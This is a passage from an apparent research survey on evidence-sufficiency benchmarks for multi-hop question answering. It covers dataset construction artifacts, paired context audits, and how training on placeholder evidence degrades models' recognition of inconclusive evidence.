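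Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) also tested for traces of how examples were constructed in *SURE-RAG*, but they did not include edited text that kept the reasoning chain intact. Their system receives a question, a proposed answer and several paragraphs, and decides whether the evidence supports the answer, refutes it or is insufficient. They built 4,026 examples from 900 HotpotQA questions, in some cases by removing supporting facts. A baseline that used only word overlap reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) of 0.610, compared with 0.895 for their system and 0.185 for always choosing the most common label, so word overlap alone gave a good deal of information about the correct label.

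In an earlier pilot based on scientific claims, the traces were worse. A baseline that used only text length scored 1.2 times as high as the intended model, and one that used only word overlap scored 1.4 times as high. Qiu and colleagues kept that dataset only as a cautionary example.

They also compared full and partial evidence for the same question and answer. Their system gave the full evidence a higher probability of support in every comparison, which is equivalent to a perfect AUC(A over D). A system could get this result either by following the chain or by detecting the deletion. The design of this system favors the second explanation, because it scores each paragraph separately against the question and answer, then passes summaries of the scores to a simple classifier. It never reads two paragraphs together, so it can detect that there is less support but not that one paragraph fails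 to connect to another.

In *Forensic Paired Auditing of Multi-Hop Retrieval with Pair-ID*, Du (2026) adds missing supporting text to the context and removes paragraphs that seem not to support the answer. Du tests the model with neither change, each change alone, and both together, checking the model's answer rather than a sufficiency label. All four combinations can exist because Du asks which change repairs a wrong answer and does not need a broken chain in untouched text.

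For example, a model had to say where the creator of the television program *Call for Help* works. It answered "LockerGnome" with the original context and again after Du added the missing support. Removing distracting paragraphs instead changed the answer to "TechTV". The model gave the right answer, "TWiT.tv", only when Du made both changes. Of the 1,190 questions that the model had first answered wrongly, 89 needed both changes to be answered correctly, and 769 stayed wrong under every combination. A test that makes one change at a time could not have distinguished these two groups.

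Du also controlled for length. On the 600 questions with missing support, adding the real supporting text corrected 30.5 percentage points more of the answers than adding unrelated text of the same length. Removing paragraphs raised accuracy by 12.7 points, and replacing them with unrelated text of equal length raised it by 9.3, so most of the gain came from removing misleading content rather than from shortening the prompt.

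A construction trace is less of a problem when the model has to give an answer. A model may detect that someone has edited the context, but it can't work out from this alone that the answer is "TWiT.tv". In the deletion audit by Tao and colleagues, a trace could also make a model lose an answer but not help it find one.

### What follows for older sufficiency scores

Trivedi and colleagues did not match the relevance of the paragraphs in their sufficiency test, so a model could score high partly by detecting that relevant text is missing.

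The same doubt applies to MuSiQue-Full. The restricted models that scored close to zero on its pairs each lacked either the question or most of the context, so none could measure how relevant the whole context was to the question. A surface-only classifier given the question and all 20 paragraphs would be a better check.

The paired AUC of 0.922 for one missing hop requires only that the complete context score higher than its incomplete version. A pair or group score requires the correct label for each context, so such a classifier might pass fewer than 92% of the pairs. For example, if the complete and incomplete versions of one question score 0.6 and 0.4, and those of another score 0.3 and 0.1, the classifier ranks both pairs correctly, but no single cutoff labels all four contexts correctly.

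Low scores are still informative, because any sign that a paragraph was replaced gives a model an extra way to detect the broken context. When the models tested by Zhang and colleagues answered questions with a supporting paragraph replaced, they missed both the gap in the reasoning and any sign of the replacement. Scores after training on such contexts are less trustworthy, because a model may learn to recognize the replacements.

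In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) give an extreme example of such learning in fact checking, where a model must recognize when there is not enough information to judge a claim. Models trained on examples with a placeholder instead of evidence had a perfect F1 on the "not enough information" label when the test examples also used placeholders. They scored 0 when the test examples had related but inconclusive evidence. The same happened on HoVer, a multi-hop fact-checking dataset, when one hop was removed from the test examples.

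Training can remove an ability a model already had. Without training, Qwen2.5-7B recognized 96.3% of 54 difficult examples that people had confirmed as inconclusive, partly because it chose the "inconclusive" label too often. After training on placeholders, it recognized 1.1%. After training on a mixture of constructions, it recognized 85.6% and was better at telling the three labels apart. Qiu and colleagues recommend stating how the examples were built alongside every score and reporting results separately for each method.

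The detectors in *ChainCheck* transferred better. After training on swapped names, they ranked complete contexts above contexts with a missing hop in 77% to 96% of pairs. Only one of the seven detectors beat the surface-only classifier's 92%, although that classifier had the advantage of being trained on missing hops. A detector that transfers well to missing hops may therefore be responding only to relevance.

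Deletion tests could include an equivalent of the consistent swap, in which a researcher deletes the annotated paragraph but supplies its fact elsewhere in different words. In the toy context, "The standoff between the US and the Soviet Union began in 1947" could replace the Cold War sentence. The new sentence shares none of the question's key words, so a detector that relies on word overlap would tend to classify the context as insufficient. A model that uses the sentence's meaning could still connect the year to India.
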